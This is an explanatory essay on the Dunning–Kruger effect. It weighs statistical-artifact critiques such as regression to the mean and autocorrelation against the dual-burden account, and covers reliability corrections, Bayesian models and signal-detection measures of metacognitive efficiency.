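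Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) had test scores and self-assessments in science literacy from 1,154 people. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, they used random numbers to model how noise distorts the usual graphs. They recommend plotting each person's self-assessment against their score, instead of plotting the difference between the two or averaging people in groups.

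In the worked example's terms, Gaze's invented people have an average estimate of 50 and a slope of 0. The top quarter would therefore underrate themselves by 37.5 points, as much as the bottom quarter overrate themselves, and both quarters would give the same average estimate. To match real data, a simulation needs some optimism, meaning an average estimate above 50, and usually a slope above 0.

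Greenberg and Cobeta gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 Americans and asked them to estimate their percentile. The bottom quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile on average and the top quarter at the 70th. To match these data, Greenberg and Cobeta simulated people whose estimates were closer to the average than their real ability was, and added six IQ points of optimism to every estimate. The simulated trend line almost exactly matched the real one.

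That match was nearly guaranteed, because a straight line has only a slope and a height, and Greenberg and Cobeta could adjust both. They chose the six points so that the average estimate would be right. Their simulation shows that these two assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but it can't show that they produced it in real people.

### Is it "autocorrelation"?

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a post by Blair Fix on the blog Economics from the Top Down, makes the stronger claim that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology". If x is a person's score and y is her self-estimate, the 1999 graphs lead readers to look at how the error, y − x, changes with x. Since x is on both sides of this comparison, Fix argues, researchers are correlating x with itself. He generated random scores and self-estimates for 1,000 people and still found a strong relation between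 error and score.

Fix is right that this comparison can create a strong relation out of unrelated numbers. If x and y are independent and equally spread out, the correlation between y − x and x is about −.71. ("Autocorrelation" is an odd name for this, since statisticians normally use the word for the correlation of a series with its own earlier values.)

But having x on both sides is not enough to produce the pattern, which depends on how people's estimates change with their scores. If everyone estimated their score perfectly, y − x would always be zero. In Greenberg and Cobeta's simulation of people with large but unbiased errors, x was also on both sides, yet the errors were unrelated to skill. In the worked example, the 0.7 in the error formula is 1 minus the slope, so it would be zero if the slope were 1.

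Several readers made a related objection in the comments on Fix's post. They argued that people who guessed their scores at random would have no insight into their own performance, so random numbers could contain the effect, although Fix had said they could not. One commenter compared this to asking people their height. If the answers were random, short people would overestimate their height and tall people would underestimate it. That would be astonishing, because people normally know how tall they are, and nobody would dismiss it as an artifact.

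The random people in Fix's simulation lack insight, but low scorers lack it no more than high scorers. The simulation is therefore a good argument against treating the pattern as proof of the dual-burden account. A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and the dual-burden account and an equal lack of insight both predict that low scorers will overrate themselves most.

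The dual-burden account could still be true. A single straight-line rule for everyone describes the rank estimates in the 1999 card-problem study well, and those estimates could have looked much the same if all the students had had equal insight. But the evidence that the weakest students could not see their own mistakes came from the training experiment, not from the rank estimates.

### Real errors, whatever the cause

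Even if regression to the mean explained the entire pattern, low scorers would still expect to do better than they do, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, agrees that the misjudgements are real whatever produces them. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation, in which those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average.

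Gelman also recommends grouping people by what they predicted and then looking at how they did. This can show the most confident students overrating themselves most, rather than the weakest students, as happens when they are grouped by score. Suppose the random error in the worked example has a standard deviation of 20. Students who put themselves at the 45th percentile then average about the 39th, while those who put themselves at the 85th average about the 61st.

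A supervisor deciding whose work to check usually hears how confident someone is before she knows how good the work is. In this class, she should discount high self-ratings heavily, even though the students who gave them are better than average.

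## What remains of the effect under better tests

The dual-burden account predicts the same quartile graphs as equal insight combined with shared optimism, so researchers have looked for tests where the two explanations predict different results. They have corrected test scores for luck, paid people to judge themselves accurately, and checked whether low scorers' self-estimates are more erratic than high scorers'. Low scorers still overestimate themselves after most of these corrections, but there is much less evidence that they have worse insight than everyone else.

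### Removing the luck from test scores

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences in skill. The rest is luck. Researchers can estimate reliability by giving the same people two tests and correlating the results. Luck makes self-estimates seem to follow skill less closely than they do. If students' estimates depend on their skill and not on their luck that day, dividing the slope of estimates against scores by the reliability gives the slope that a perfect test would have shown.

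In 2002, Krueger and Mueller corrected two data sets for unreliable scores, and much of the low scorers' overestimation disappeared. Dunning still cites the reply he wrote with Kruger as evidence that the pattern remains when researchers reduce this unreliability.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, applied the correction for unreliability to a university psychology exam. Before leaving the exam, 124 students estimated their scores and percentiles. The researchers used a second exam five weeks later to estimate reliability, which was about .5. The bottom quarter of students had overestimated their rank by 49 percentile points, and the correction reduced this by only about 5. It reduced their overestimate of their score from 8.4 points out of 40 to 7.2. The top quarter had underestimated their score by 1.7 points, and the correction removed nearly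 all of that error.

The correction did so little at the bottom because the students' estimates barely followed their ranks. The bottom quarter ranked at the 15th percentile on average and guessed the 61st, while the top quarter ranked at the 87th and guessed the 73rd. That slope of about 0.17, divided by the ranks' reliability of 0.52, rises to about 0.32, still far below 1. So an unreliable exam did not cause most of the errors, but uncertainty that all the students shared still could have.

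Ehrlinger and her colleagues got a similar result from 58 college debaters, who judged their own performance over six rounds before hearing the results. The weakest quarter thought they had won nearly 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The strongest quarter were also too optimistic. They thought they had won 95% but had won 77%. The judges' scores had a reliability of .85, so there was little measurement error to correct for, and the correction hardly changed the result.

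Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, removed the luck by using different exams to measure skill and overestimation. This avoids double dipping. Let β be the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill. The usual comparison, which uses one exam for both, gets β wrong, on average, by

bias = −(1 + β) × (luck's share of the variation in scores)

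If everyone overrates their skill by the same amount, overconfidence is unrelated to skill and β is zero. If luck also accounts for half the variation in scores, the usual comparison still gives −0.5, so overestimation appears to fall by half a point for each extra point scored.

Their remedy is to bring in a second measure of skill, in this case each student's first-year grade average:

β = covariance(overestimation, grade average) ÷ covariance(exam grade, grade average)

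For example, suppose students with a grade average one point higher score 0.8 points higher on the exam and overestimate themselves by 0.4 points less. Then β is −0.4 ÷ 0.8, or −0.5. Luck on the exam no longer distorts the result, because it had no effect on the students' first-year grades.

Feld and his colleagues collected grade predictions from 75 economics students at Maastricht University four weeks before an exam. Students who predicted their grade to within a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 10, could win a €20 voucher in a lottery. The less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relation between skill and overconfidence was significantly weaker than in the usual comparison.

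This method assumes that luck in the first-year grades is unrelated to overconfidence. That could be wrong if, for example, overconfident students had prepared too little in their first year and got lower grades than their skill deserved. Even if the assumption holds, the result doesn't favour the dual-burden account. A negative β means only that students' beliefs about their skill rise by less than a point for each point of actual skill, which we'd also expect if everyone were equally unsure. Because the students made their predictions weeks before the exam, the study could not test whether they recognised their own wrong answers.

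Feld and his colleagues also criticised both sides of the earlier dispute. They rightly point out that Krueger and Mueller could easily have missed a real relation because their measures were so noisy. The test used to sort people and the test used to measure their overestimation correlated only .17 in the hard version and .56 in the easy one. Their objection to Ehrlinger, that dividing by the reliability makes the bias worse, is less convincing. This is true of the slope of overestimation against scores, but Ehrlinger and her colleagues report starting from the slope of the estimates themselves, for which the division is the standard correction.

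### Paying people to be accurate

Low scorers might know that they did badly and prefer not to admit it. Ehrlinger and her colleagues tested this in three experiments by giving people a reason to be honest.

In the first experiment, 46 gun owners at a shooting competition took a ten-question quiz on firearms and stated how sure they were of each answer. Some of them could double their $5 payment if their average confidence came within five percentage points of their score. The offer did not make their confidence more accurate, and the lowest scorers became, if anything, slightly more overconfident. In the second experiment, 57 undergraduates took a logic test, and some of them could win $100 by estimating their score exactly. The experimenter showed them the bills. Nobody won the $100, and only two students came close enough for a smaller prize. In the third, the researchers told some of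 42 undergraduates that a professor would interview them about their reasoning. This did not reduce overconfidence either.

The bottom quarters in these experiments contained only 8, 16 and 11 people, compared across two conditions, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, if low scorers had been lying, $100 should have made a visible difference. The results are good evidence that most of them sincerely believed their estimates. But people would be sincerely mistaken under both the noise-plus-bias and dual-burden accounts, so the experiments can't help us choose between them.

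Ehrlinger and her colleagues also calculated that low scorers misjudged their rank mainly because they overestimated their own scores. Using the exam and three of the 1999 studies, they worked out how much weight people gave to their own estimated score and to the score they expected from an average classmate, then replaced each estimate in turn with the true figure. If the bottom quarter had known their own scores, they would have put their test performance at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th. If they had known only the average score, they would have put it at the 63rd, because they had overestimated their classmates too.

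So low scorers are mainly wrong about themselves, as Kruger and Dunning claimed, but regression to the mean would produce the same result.

### Are low scorers' estimates more erratic?

In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two tests that should not detect an effect if the data reflect only regression to the mean and shared optimism. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) explain and apply both tests in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware*.

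Both tests start by fitting a straight line to people's self-estimates, plotted against their measured ability. The line accounts for the optimism people share and for the weak overall relation between self-estimates and ability, so any evidence for the effect would be in how people's estimates depart from the line.

The first test measures how far each person's estimate lies from the line, in either direction, and correlates that distance with ability. If less able people judge themselves more erratically, the correlation will be negative. The second test checks whether a curve fits better than the line. If weak performers have little insight and strong performers have more, estimates should hardly rise with ability at the bottom of the scale and rise steeply at the top. In the worked example of a class with equal insight, neither test would show an effect, because all the students' estimates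 follow the same straight line with random errors of the same size.

Gignac and Zajenkowski applied the tests to general intelligence. They found the Dunning–Kruger pattern when they sorted people into quartiles, but the relation between measured and self-assessed intelligence was essentially a straight line, and the errors around that line were not significantly larger for low scorers.

Hofer and her colleagues asked 281 people, most of them university students, to estimate their IQs before taking verbal, numerical and spatial tests. The table gives the results for each ability and for the average of the three.

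| Ability | Dunning–Kruger pattern in quartiles | Correlation between ability and size of error | Better fit from a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | −.06 | No |
| Verbal | Yes | −.17 | Uncertain |
| Numerical | No | .04 | Only because of one person |
| Spatial | Yes | .03 | No |

Only the verbal correlation was statistically significant. The curve for verbal ability improved the fit, but this was not robust when the researchers resampled their data. The participants' average IQ was about 109, so the study included few of the low performers that the theory is about.

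Creativity is harder to judge in oneself because there is no answer key. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, asked 425 people in one study and 317 in another to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Independent raters scored the ideas. Before and after the task, participants rated how creative their ideas were, both in general and compared with other people's, giving four ratings per study.

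When the researchers sorted people into quartiles, the Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared in all eight cases. The correlation between creativity and size of error was also negative in all eight, but it was small, from −.05 to −.13, and significant in only four. A curve fitted better than a line in one case, where it explained an extra 1% of the variation, and the second study did not reproduce this result.

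People in these studies were modest when they compared themselves with others. In the first study, they put themselves at 43 out of 100 on average after the task. The bottom quarter overrated themselves by 24 points, and the top quarter underrated themselves by 38. The noise-plus-bias account predicts this reversal, with the top quarter further off than the bottom, for a pessimistic group.

The small correlations don't rule out a small difference in insight. Lebuda and her colleagues calculate that they would need more than 780 people to detect a correlation of .1 reliably. The eight negative results are also not independent, because the same people gave four ratings each and those ratings were strongly related.

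Both tests could also miss a real difference in insight. People who have no idea how they did may all guess about the same number, such as 60 out of 100. Their estimates would then be less scattered than those of people with some insight, and the first test could wrongly suggest that they have more insight. The second test avoids this problem, but if the false-consensus effect makes strong performers underrate their rank, it would flatten the line at the top and hide the curve. So these studies are good evidence against a large gap in insight between weak and strong performers, but poor evidence against a small one.

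### How many low scorers are badly wrong?

An average error can't show how many people make a large one. If the bottom quarter overestimates by 20 points on average, everyone in it may overestimate by 20 points, or half may overestimate by 40 while the rest are accurate.

In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (2017), Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues gave 1,154 participants a 25-question test of science literacy, asked them to rate their ability to answer each question, and sorted them by how accurate their self-ratings were. Eric Gaze, who worked on the study, reports in Social Science Space's *Unskilled But Aware* (2023) that 16.5% of the bottom quarter of scorers significantly overestimated themselves and 3.9% significantly underestimated themselves. He describes the remaining 80% or so as fairly good at estimating their real ability.

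Dunning objects that Nuhfer and his colleagues collected detailed self-assessments and then discarded much of the detail by using crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. The cut-off matters a great deal. In the 1999 grammar study, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 18.5 percentage points on average, so a cut-off of 20 points would not count the average member of that group as overconfident. An error of 52 points, as on the card problems, would count as overconfidence under any reasonable cut-off.

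The figure of 16.5% is therefore evidence against the popular idea that low scorers are generally deluded, but it doesn't show that their errors are harmless or that they have as much insight as high scorers. Low scorers were about four times as likely to badly overestimate themselves as to badly underestimate themselves. Nuhfer and his colleagues also found that experts assess themselves more accurately than novices, as Kruger and Dunning would expect.

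*Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026) analysed 11,229 scores on the same test. This time each participant gave a single overall estimate of their score after finishing. Participants had little at stake, so some probably clicked through without reading the questions. Nuhfer and Fleisher simulated 11,229 sets of random answers to see what those participants' results would look like. They estimate that at least 90% of participants took the test seriously, judged themselves reasonably well, and were as likely to slightly underestimate their scores as to slightly overestimate them. People answering at random could account for nearly all of the very large overestimates.

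This is a serious concern for unpaid online tests, where a high self-rating may come from someone who never tried. But it doesn't establish that low effort caused the effect, because a person who tried hard and knew almost nothing might get a similar score. Low effort also can't explain the results on the 1999 card problems, since a little training let the low scorers see nearly all their errors.

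In *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, Hall and Smith (2026) found hardly any sign of the Dunning–Kruger effect among students in an introductory political science course. Over 11 semesters, they tested whether telling students how much they knew about politics would reduce their overconfidence. It never did, mainly, they think, because there was little overconfidence to reduce. They suggest that earlier studies may have overstated the Dunning–Kruger effect or produced it by the way they measured knowledge. However, students who sign up for a politics course are not typical citizens, and they may expect a test of political knowledge to be hard.

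### Are the most able the most overconfident?

In 2026 the University of Bath announced research suggesting that the usual reading of the Dunning–Kruger effect may be the wrong way round. Chris Dawson of Bath and David de Meza of the London School of Economics argue as follows:

1. Because test scores depend partly on luck, sorting people by score makes low scorers look too confident and high scorers too modest.
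2. A statistical model that allows for randomness in both the scores and the estimates removes this distortion.
3. In large sets of replication data, with thousands of participants, such a model shows that more able people tend to be more overconfident.

The first step, the familiar argument about double dipping, is correct. But it explains only why the usual comparison exaggerates the overconfidence of low scorers, and establishing the reversal requires much more.

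If people's estimates rise by b points for each point of real skill, their overconfidence (the estimate minus the skill) changes by b − 1 points. More able people are therefore more overconfident only if b is greater than 1. Luck in test scores shrinks the observed slope to b times the test's reliability, as long as people's estimates don't reflect their luck. So the Dunning–Kruger pattern reverses only if the observed slope is greater than the test's reliability.

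Older data allow a rough check of this, based on the line through the average scores and estimates of the bottom and top quarters.

| Test | Observed slope of estimated score | Would the correction reverse the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 psychology exam | 0.20 | No, since the reliability was .50 |
| 1999 logical reasoning | About 0 | No |
| 1999 card problems | 0.35 | Only if the reliability was below .35 |
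| 1999 grammar | 0.55 | Only if the reliability was below .55 |

Grammar is the only test on which a reversal is at all plausible. A reliability below .55 would be low for a 20-question test but not absurd, since Hofer and her colleagues' 20-question verbal test had a reliability of .65. On the psychology exam, the corrected slope is only 0.4, so less able students are still more overconfident. Feld and his colleagues also corrected for luck and found that less skilled students were more overconfident.

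This correction can also mislead when people estimate their scores after a test, because they then know something about their luck. If every student in a class knows exactly how many questions she got right, the observed slope is 1. If half the variation in scores is luck, dividing that slope by the reliability gives 2, and the most able students seem very overconfident even though every estimate is correct. A model that allows for randomness in scores and estimates must also allow for the randomness they share. The university's announcement gives neither the corrected slopes nor the details of the model, so the reversal is best treated as unsettled.

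The reversal also supports the paper's main theory. In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability. They do not mention the Dunning–Kruger effect in their abstract. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, Dawson argues that overconfidence works like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. Overconfident people take on things that are too hard for them, but able people make fewer or less damaging mistakes when they do so. Able people also gain more, because confidence gets people promoted and ability determines whether they succeed afterwards. Other people can therefore reasonably take high self-belief as evidence of ability.

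The theory explains why able people might overrate themselves more, but it doesn't show that they do. Self-belief is also a weak signal of ability in practice, since Zell and Krizan found only low correlations between the two.

Even if the reversal is real, it would not entirely refute the dual-burden account, because a skilled person may overestimate her total score by more than an unskilled person does and still be better at spotting her own wrong answers.

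### What "the effect" means

The name "Dunning–Kruger effect" can refer either to the pattern of errors or to the dual-burden explanation of it. A 2022 exchange in *The Psychologist* shows how much confusion this ambiguity causes.

McIntosh and Della Sala argued that statistical artifacts explain the effect, and Dunning replied that they had dismissed it as having "no real existence". McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, answered that they had not said this. They think the pattern is strong, but so heavily shaped by artifacts that it provides no real evidence for the dual-burden account.

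They also accuse Dunning, rightly, of switching between the two meanings. He treats the effect as an explanation when he complains that his critics confuse the idea behind it with the way researchers measure it. Later he treats it as a pattern, writing that the effect is real whatever produces it. That second statement is true, but it doesn't support the explanation.

Once the meanings are separated, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Dunning points out that the pattern persists when Feld and his colleagues use a separate measure of skill, and acknowledges that it gets somewhat smaller. McIntosh and Della Sala accept this, but reply that regression to the mean does not depend on luck, so the remaining pattern still doesn't show that low scorers have less insight.

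McIntosh and Della Sala dispute Dunning's other evidence. Dunning cites a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, though this group believed many myths and knew the least. He also cites a study in which the people worst at telling fake news from real news were the most willing to share fake news. McIntosh and Della Sala object that these studies come close to measuring one thing twice, because someone who can't recognise fake news will share more of it, and someone who believes myths about autism will do badly on a test that asks about those myths.

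This is a fair objection to the finding about sharing fake news. It is less convincing for the autism survey, because claiming to know as much as a doctor is different from believing a myth. When self-estimates loosely follow knowledge, people who rate themselves higher should still know a little more on average. So if the people who made that claim really knew less than everyone else, regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation.

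In an experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the model that best fitted the data was one in which weak performers were worse at judging their own answers. Dunning takes this as support for the dual-burden account, but McIntosh and Della Sala reply that this difference in judgement improved the fit only slightly and explained only a small part of the pattern.

Both sides make concessions that matter more than their dispute about the name. Dunning accepts that the cause of the pattern is still disputed, and that it may be that self-judgement is noisy and unreliable. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that some overconfidence has psychological causes, for instance when a person applies a wrong rule believing it to be right. They also expect suitable methods to show that the poorest performers are often the worst at telling their successes from their failures. They point out that this would not make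 those people overconfident. Anna, the student who was 60% sure of every quiz answer, could not tell which ones were wrong, but she did not overrate herself.

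## Whether weak performers are worse at judging single answers

Suppose Clara and Daniel each get four out of ten quiz questions right, and each thinks they got six right. Clara trusts her four right answers and two of her wrong ones, so she judges eight of her ten answers correctly. Daniel trusts all six of his wrong answers and doubts the four right ones, so he misjudges every answer. They overestimate their total scores by the same amount, but Clara is far better at telling which of her answers are right.

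An accurate global estimate isn't good evidence of insight either, because each person makes only one and it may be a lucky guess. The dual-burden account says that unskilled people can't see their errors. That is a claim about single answers, so the best way to test it is to ask people about them.

People's ratings of their overall knowledge and their certainty about single answers can give opposite impressions of how well they judge themselves. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Claessens and colleagues in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a multiple-choice quiz about Covid-19 and then rated their knowledge out of ten. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the questions right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves at around seven. By the usual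 comparison of ratings with scores, the least knowledgeable overrated themselves most. But the visitors had also said how certain they were of each answer, and the worst performers were considerably less certain than the best, so they had some sense of how little they knew that didn't show in their overall ratings.

### Prior beliefs and fallible impressions

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) collected only global estimates but tried to infer from them how well people judge single answers. Their model assumes that people start with a belief about their own ability, take the test, and form an impression of whether each answer was right. They then combine their initial belief with those impressions to estimate their score.

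Two formulas describe the impressions. The chance that she answers a question correctly is

p = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

and the chance that she believes she answered it correctly is

P(X = 1) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

- θ is her ability as she sees it, and β is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale.
- g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 when a question has five options.
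- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.
- X is 1 if she believes her answer was right and 0 if she believes it was wrong.
- ε is her error rate, the chance that her impression of an answer is mistaken.

If her ability matches the question's difficulty, p is 0.6. If it is two points higher, p is about 0.9, and if it is two points lower, p is about 0.3. In the second formula, the term (1 − ε) × p covers right answers that she recognises as right, and the rest covers wrong answers that she believes are right.

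The error rate determines how much she can learn from her impressions. When ε is 0, an extremely able person believes that all her answers are right, and someone who guesses every answer believes that 20% are right. When ε is 0.4, these figures become 60% and 44%, so feeling good about a test is only weak evidence of ability. When ε is 0.5, both people believe that half their answers are right, so they can't learn anything about their ability from their impressions.

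She combines her impressions with her initial belief using Bayes' rule. She weights each possible level of ability by how likely she thought it was before the test and how well it explains her impressions. In a simplified example with only two levels, a student thinks she is either a strong student who gets 80% of questions right or a weak one who gets 40% right. She takes a ten-question test and estimates her score.

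| Her initial belief that she is strong | Error rate ε | Estimate if 3 answers seem right | Estimate if 9 answers seem right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

A higher error rate brings the two estimates closer together, because she relies less on her impressions and more on her initial belief. A more optimistic initial belief raises both estimates.

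The full model, which allows for every level of ability, behaves the same way. When Jansen and colleagues made the prior belief more optimistic, all the simulated people gave higher estimates. When they made it pessimistic, everyone except the lowest scorers underestimated themselves. Raising ε flattened the line relating estimates to scores. Even with ε at 0, low scorers overestimated themselves and the highest scorers slightly underestimated themselves, because ten questions are limited evidence, so a sensible person still gives some weight to her prior belief.

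This adds a psychological reason for the noise to the noise-plus-bias account. Dunning had said that the regression argument lacked such a reason. People's estimates follow their performance loosely because they reason sensibly from poor evidence, and weak performers need not be worse than others at recognising their errors.

### One error rate or several

To represent the dual-burden account, Jansen and colleagues built a second version of the model in which the error rate falls as the score rises:

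ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who gets every question wrong, and α is how much lower the error rate is for someone with a perfect score. If α is 0, everyone has the same error rate and the two versions are identical. If α is above 0, the line relating estimates to scores becomes a curve that is flatter among low scorers.

The two versions differ most for people with very high or very low scores, who are rare. Jansen and colleagues therefore repeated the 1999 grammar and logical reasoning tests online with about 4,000 people each. After excluding, among others, people who twice failed questions about the instructions or finished in under five minutes, they had 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logical reasoning. On the 20-question grammar test, people got 10.2 questions right on average but thought they had got 12.5. On the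 logic test, they got 9.5 and thought they had got 10.9.

The table shows the best-fitting error rates. Its last two columns give the typical distance, in questions, between the estimate the model predicted and the estimate the person gave, calculated from the reported squared errors.

| Test | Same ε for everyone | Varying ε: score of 0 | Varying ε: perfect score | Typical miss, same ε | Typical miss, varying ε |
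|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3.97 | 3.94 |

Letting error rates vary improved the fit by 37 for grammar and 57 for logic, on a test where any value above 3.84 counts as significant. The version with varying error rates also did better on a measure that penalises models for extra parameters. A curve fitted both data sets better than a straight line, a result that the smaller studies of intelligence and creativity had mostly failed to find.

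But letting the error rate vary brought the predictions closer to people's real estimates by only about 0.02 questions out of 20 for grammar and 0.03 for logic. With 3,500 people, even a very small difference can be highly statistically significant. McIntosh and Della Sala object that the difference in error rates mattered only at the extreme ends of the range and was invisible when Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quartile. Jansen and colleagues had noticed this too, but they rightly took it as a reason to stop using quartiles, since four averages are too coarse to reveal a curve. Still, if a difference in error rates can't be seen in a quartile graph, it can't be the main reason why those graphs look as they do.

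Their earlier conference paper, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used the same approach in two experiments and found only weak support for a link between performance and metacognitive ability.

ε may also not measure what its name suggests. Jansen and colleagues never asked participants about single answers. They inferred the error rates from how slowly people's overall estimates of their performance rose with their scores. Taken literally, an ε of 0.35 for a perfect score means that someone who answered all 20 questions correctly would believe seven of her answers were wrong, which seems far too many. Jansen and colleagues also found that they could produce similar curves by changing how firmly people held their prior beliefs. Weak performers might therefore judge single answers as well as everyone else but be slower to revise those beliefs. For this reason, Jansen and colleagues apply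 their conclusions to people's general capacity to learn from their performance rather than to any one parameter.

### Measuring the evidence behind an answer

Asking people how confident they are in each answer avoids this guesswork about ε. But weak performers should have lower metacognitive sensitivity because they guess more, so researchers need to test whether it is lower than their weak performance alone would explain.

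We can check this with signal detection theory, a mathematical description of how people decide when their evidence is uncertain. Suppose someone solves a series of puzzles, each with one candidate solution on the left and one on the right. Studying a puzzle gives her evidence, which we can represent as a number that is positive if the evidence favours the left and negative if it favours the right. The evidence is noisy, so it sometimes favours the wrong side. Over many puzzles, the numbers form two bell curves, one centred above zero for puzzles where the left is correct and one centred below zero for those where the right is correct.

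The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). If d′ is 0, the curves lie on top of each other and she can only guess. If she always picks the side the evidence favours, she gets 69% of the puzzles right with a d′ of 1, 84% with a d′ of 2 and 93% with a d′ of 3.

Researchers can't observe the evidence, so they calculate d′ from her choices:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

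H is how often she picks the left when the left is correct, and F is how often she picks the left when the right is correct. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If she picks the left on 84% of the puzzles where the left is correct and 16% of those where the right is correct, her d′ is z(H) − z(F), or about 1 − (−1) = 2.

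Someone else might have equally good evidence but a habit of favouring the left. He picks left 93% of the time when it is correct and 31% when it is wrong. He gets fewer puzzles right overall, but his d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5), which is also 2. So d′ measures the quality of the evidence separately from a habit of favouring one side.

She can use the same evidence to judge how confident to be. She is probably right if it strongly favours one side, but may well be wrong if it is close to zero. An ideal judge of her own answers would base her confidence on exactly the evidence she used to choose them, so her confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as her d′ allowed.

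Researchers compare real people with this ideal judge. They measure how well a person's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, then calculate the d′ an ideal judge would need to achieve the same separation. The result is meta-d′, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d′.

Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of the two:

efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

An ideal judge has an efficiency of 1. If a person's d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, her efficiency is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as her losing 30% of the evidence behind her answers by the time she judges her confidence. Efficiency can exceed 1. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* gives the example of someone who answers under time pressure and may then think of more evidence before she rates her confidence.

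The ratio distinguishes people who lack the information to spot their mistakes from people who have it but don't use it. A short-sighted driver who guesses at distant road signs can't tell which guesses were right, because he can't see the signs well enough. Another driver sees some signs clearly and others poorly, but is equally confident about all of them. Both have low sensitivity, but only the second driver has low efficiency.

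This matters for review-seeking because someone who lacks information can still know that she lacks it. Suppose two people judge their own answers ideally, with an efficiency of 1 and perfect calibration, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 3. Each asks for a check whenever she is less than 75% sure. Signal detection theory gives the following results.

| | Weak performer (d′ = 1) | Strong performer (d′ = 3) |
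|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 69% | 93% |
| Answers she asks about | 67% | 10% |
| Right answers she asks about | 60% | 7% |
| Wrong answers she asks about | 82% | 54% |
| Unchecked mistakes, as a share of all answers | 5.5% | 3.1% |

The weak performer is bad at telling which of her answers are wrong, and she asks for review of most of her right answers too. But because she is unsure about so much, she leaves almost as few mistakes unchecked as the strong performer does. Her poor judgement mostly wastes the reviewer's time, though it would be much more dangerous if she were also overconfident.

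### Confidence in 90 puzzles

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, used these measures to test the dual-burden account on a reasoning task. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data.

The participants were 151 current or former university students, mostly from Edinburgh. In each puzzle, they saw a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing and chose which of two shapes completed the pattern. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds. Participants first solved 48 baseline puzzles, which McIntosh and colleagues used to measure skill. They then solved 90 test puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on the test puzzles.

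The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared when skill was measured on separate puzzles, so that the same scores weren't used to calculate both skill and estimation error. Skill correlated −.57 with the error in estimated rank and −.43 with the error in estimated score, so less skilled people tended to overestimate themselves more, or underestimate themselves less.

The confidence ratings for single answers gave these correlations with d′ on the same puzzles.

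| Measure | Correlation with d′ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | .66 | .50 to .80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ ÷ d′) | −.13 | −.29 to .05 |
| Metacognitive bias (average confidence) | .30 | .13 to .45 |

Weak performers were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they used the evidence they had as efficiently as strong performers did. On average, meta-d′ was about equal to d′ at all levels of performance, so people seemed to base their confidence and their answers on the same information.

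Kruger and Dunning could claim the relation between sensitivity and performance as support for the dual burden. McIntosh and colleagues argue that this relation is almost inevitable, because people who don't know the right answers usually won't know which of their answers are right. They think the dual-burden account becomes interesting only if unskilled people also process their evidence less well. If they did, efficiency should have risen with d′, but it didn't.

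One weakness of this test is that efficiency is calculated by dividing by d′. If someone's measured d′ is too low by chance, their efficiency will look too high, which creates a negative correlation that could hide a small positive one. When d′ is close to zero, the ratio can become implausibly large, and McIntosh and colleagues removed six people for this reason. However, efficiency was also unrelated to skill on the baseline puzzles, with a correlation of −.12 and an interval from −.28 to .05. Chance errors in d′ measured on the test puzzles should affect that comparison much less. A large advantage for skilled people is therefore unlikely, at least on these puzzles.

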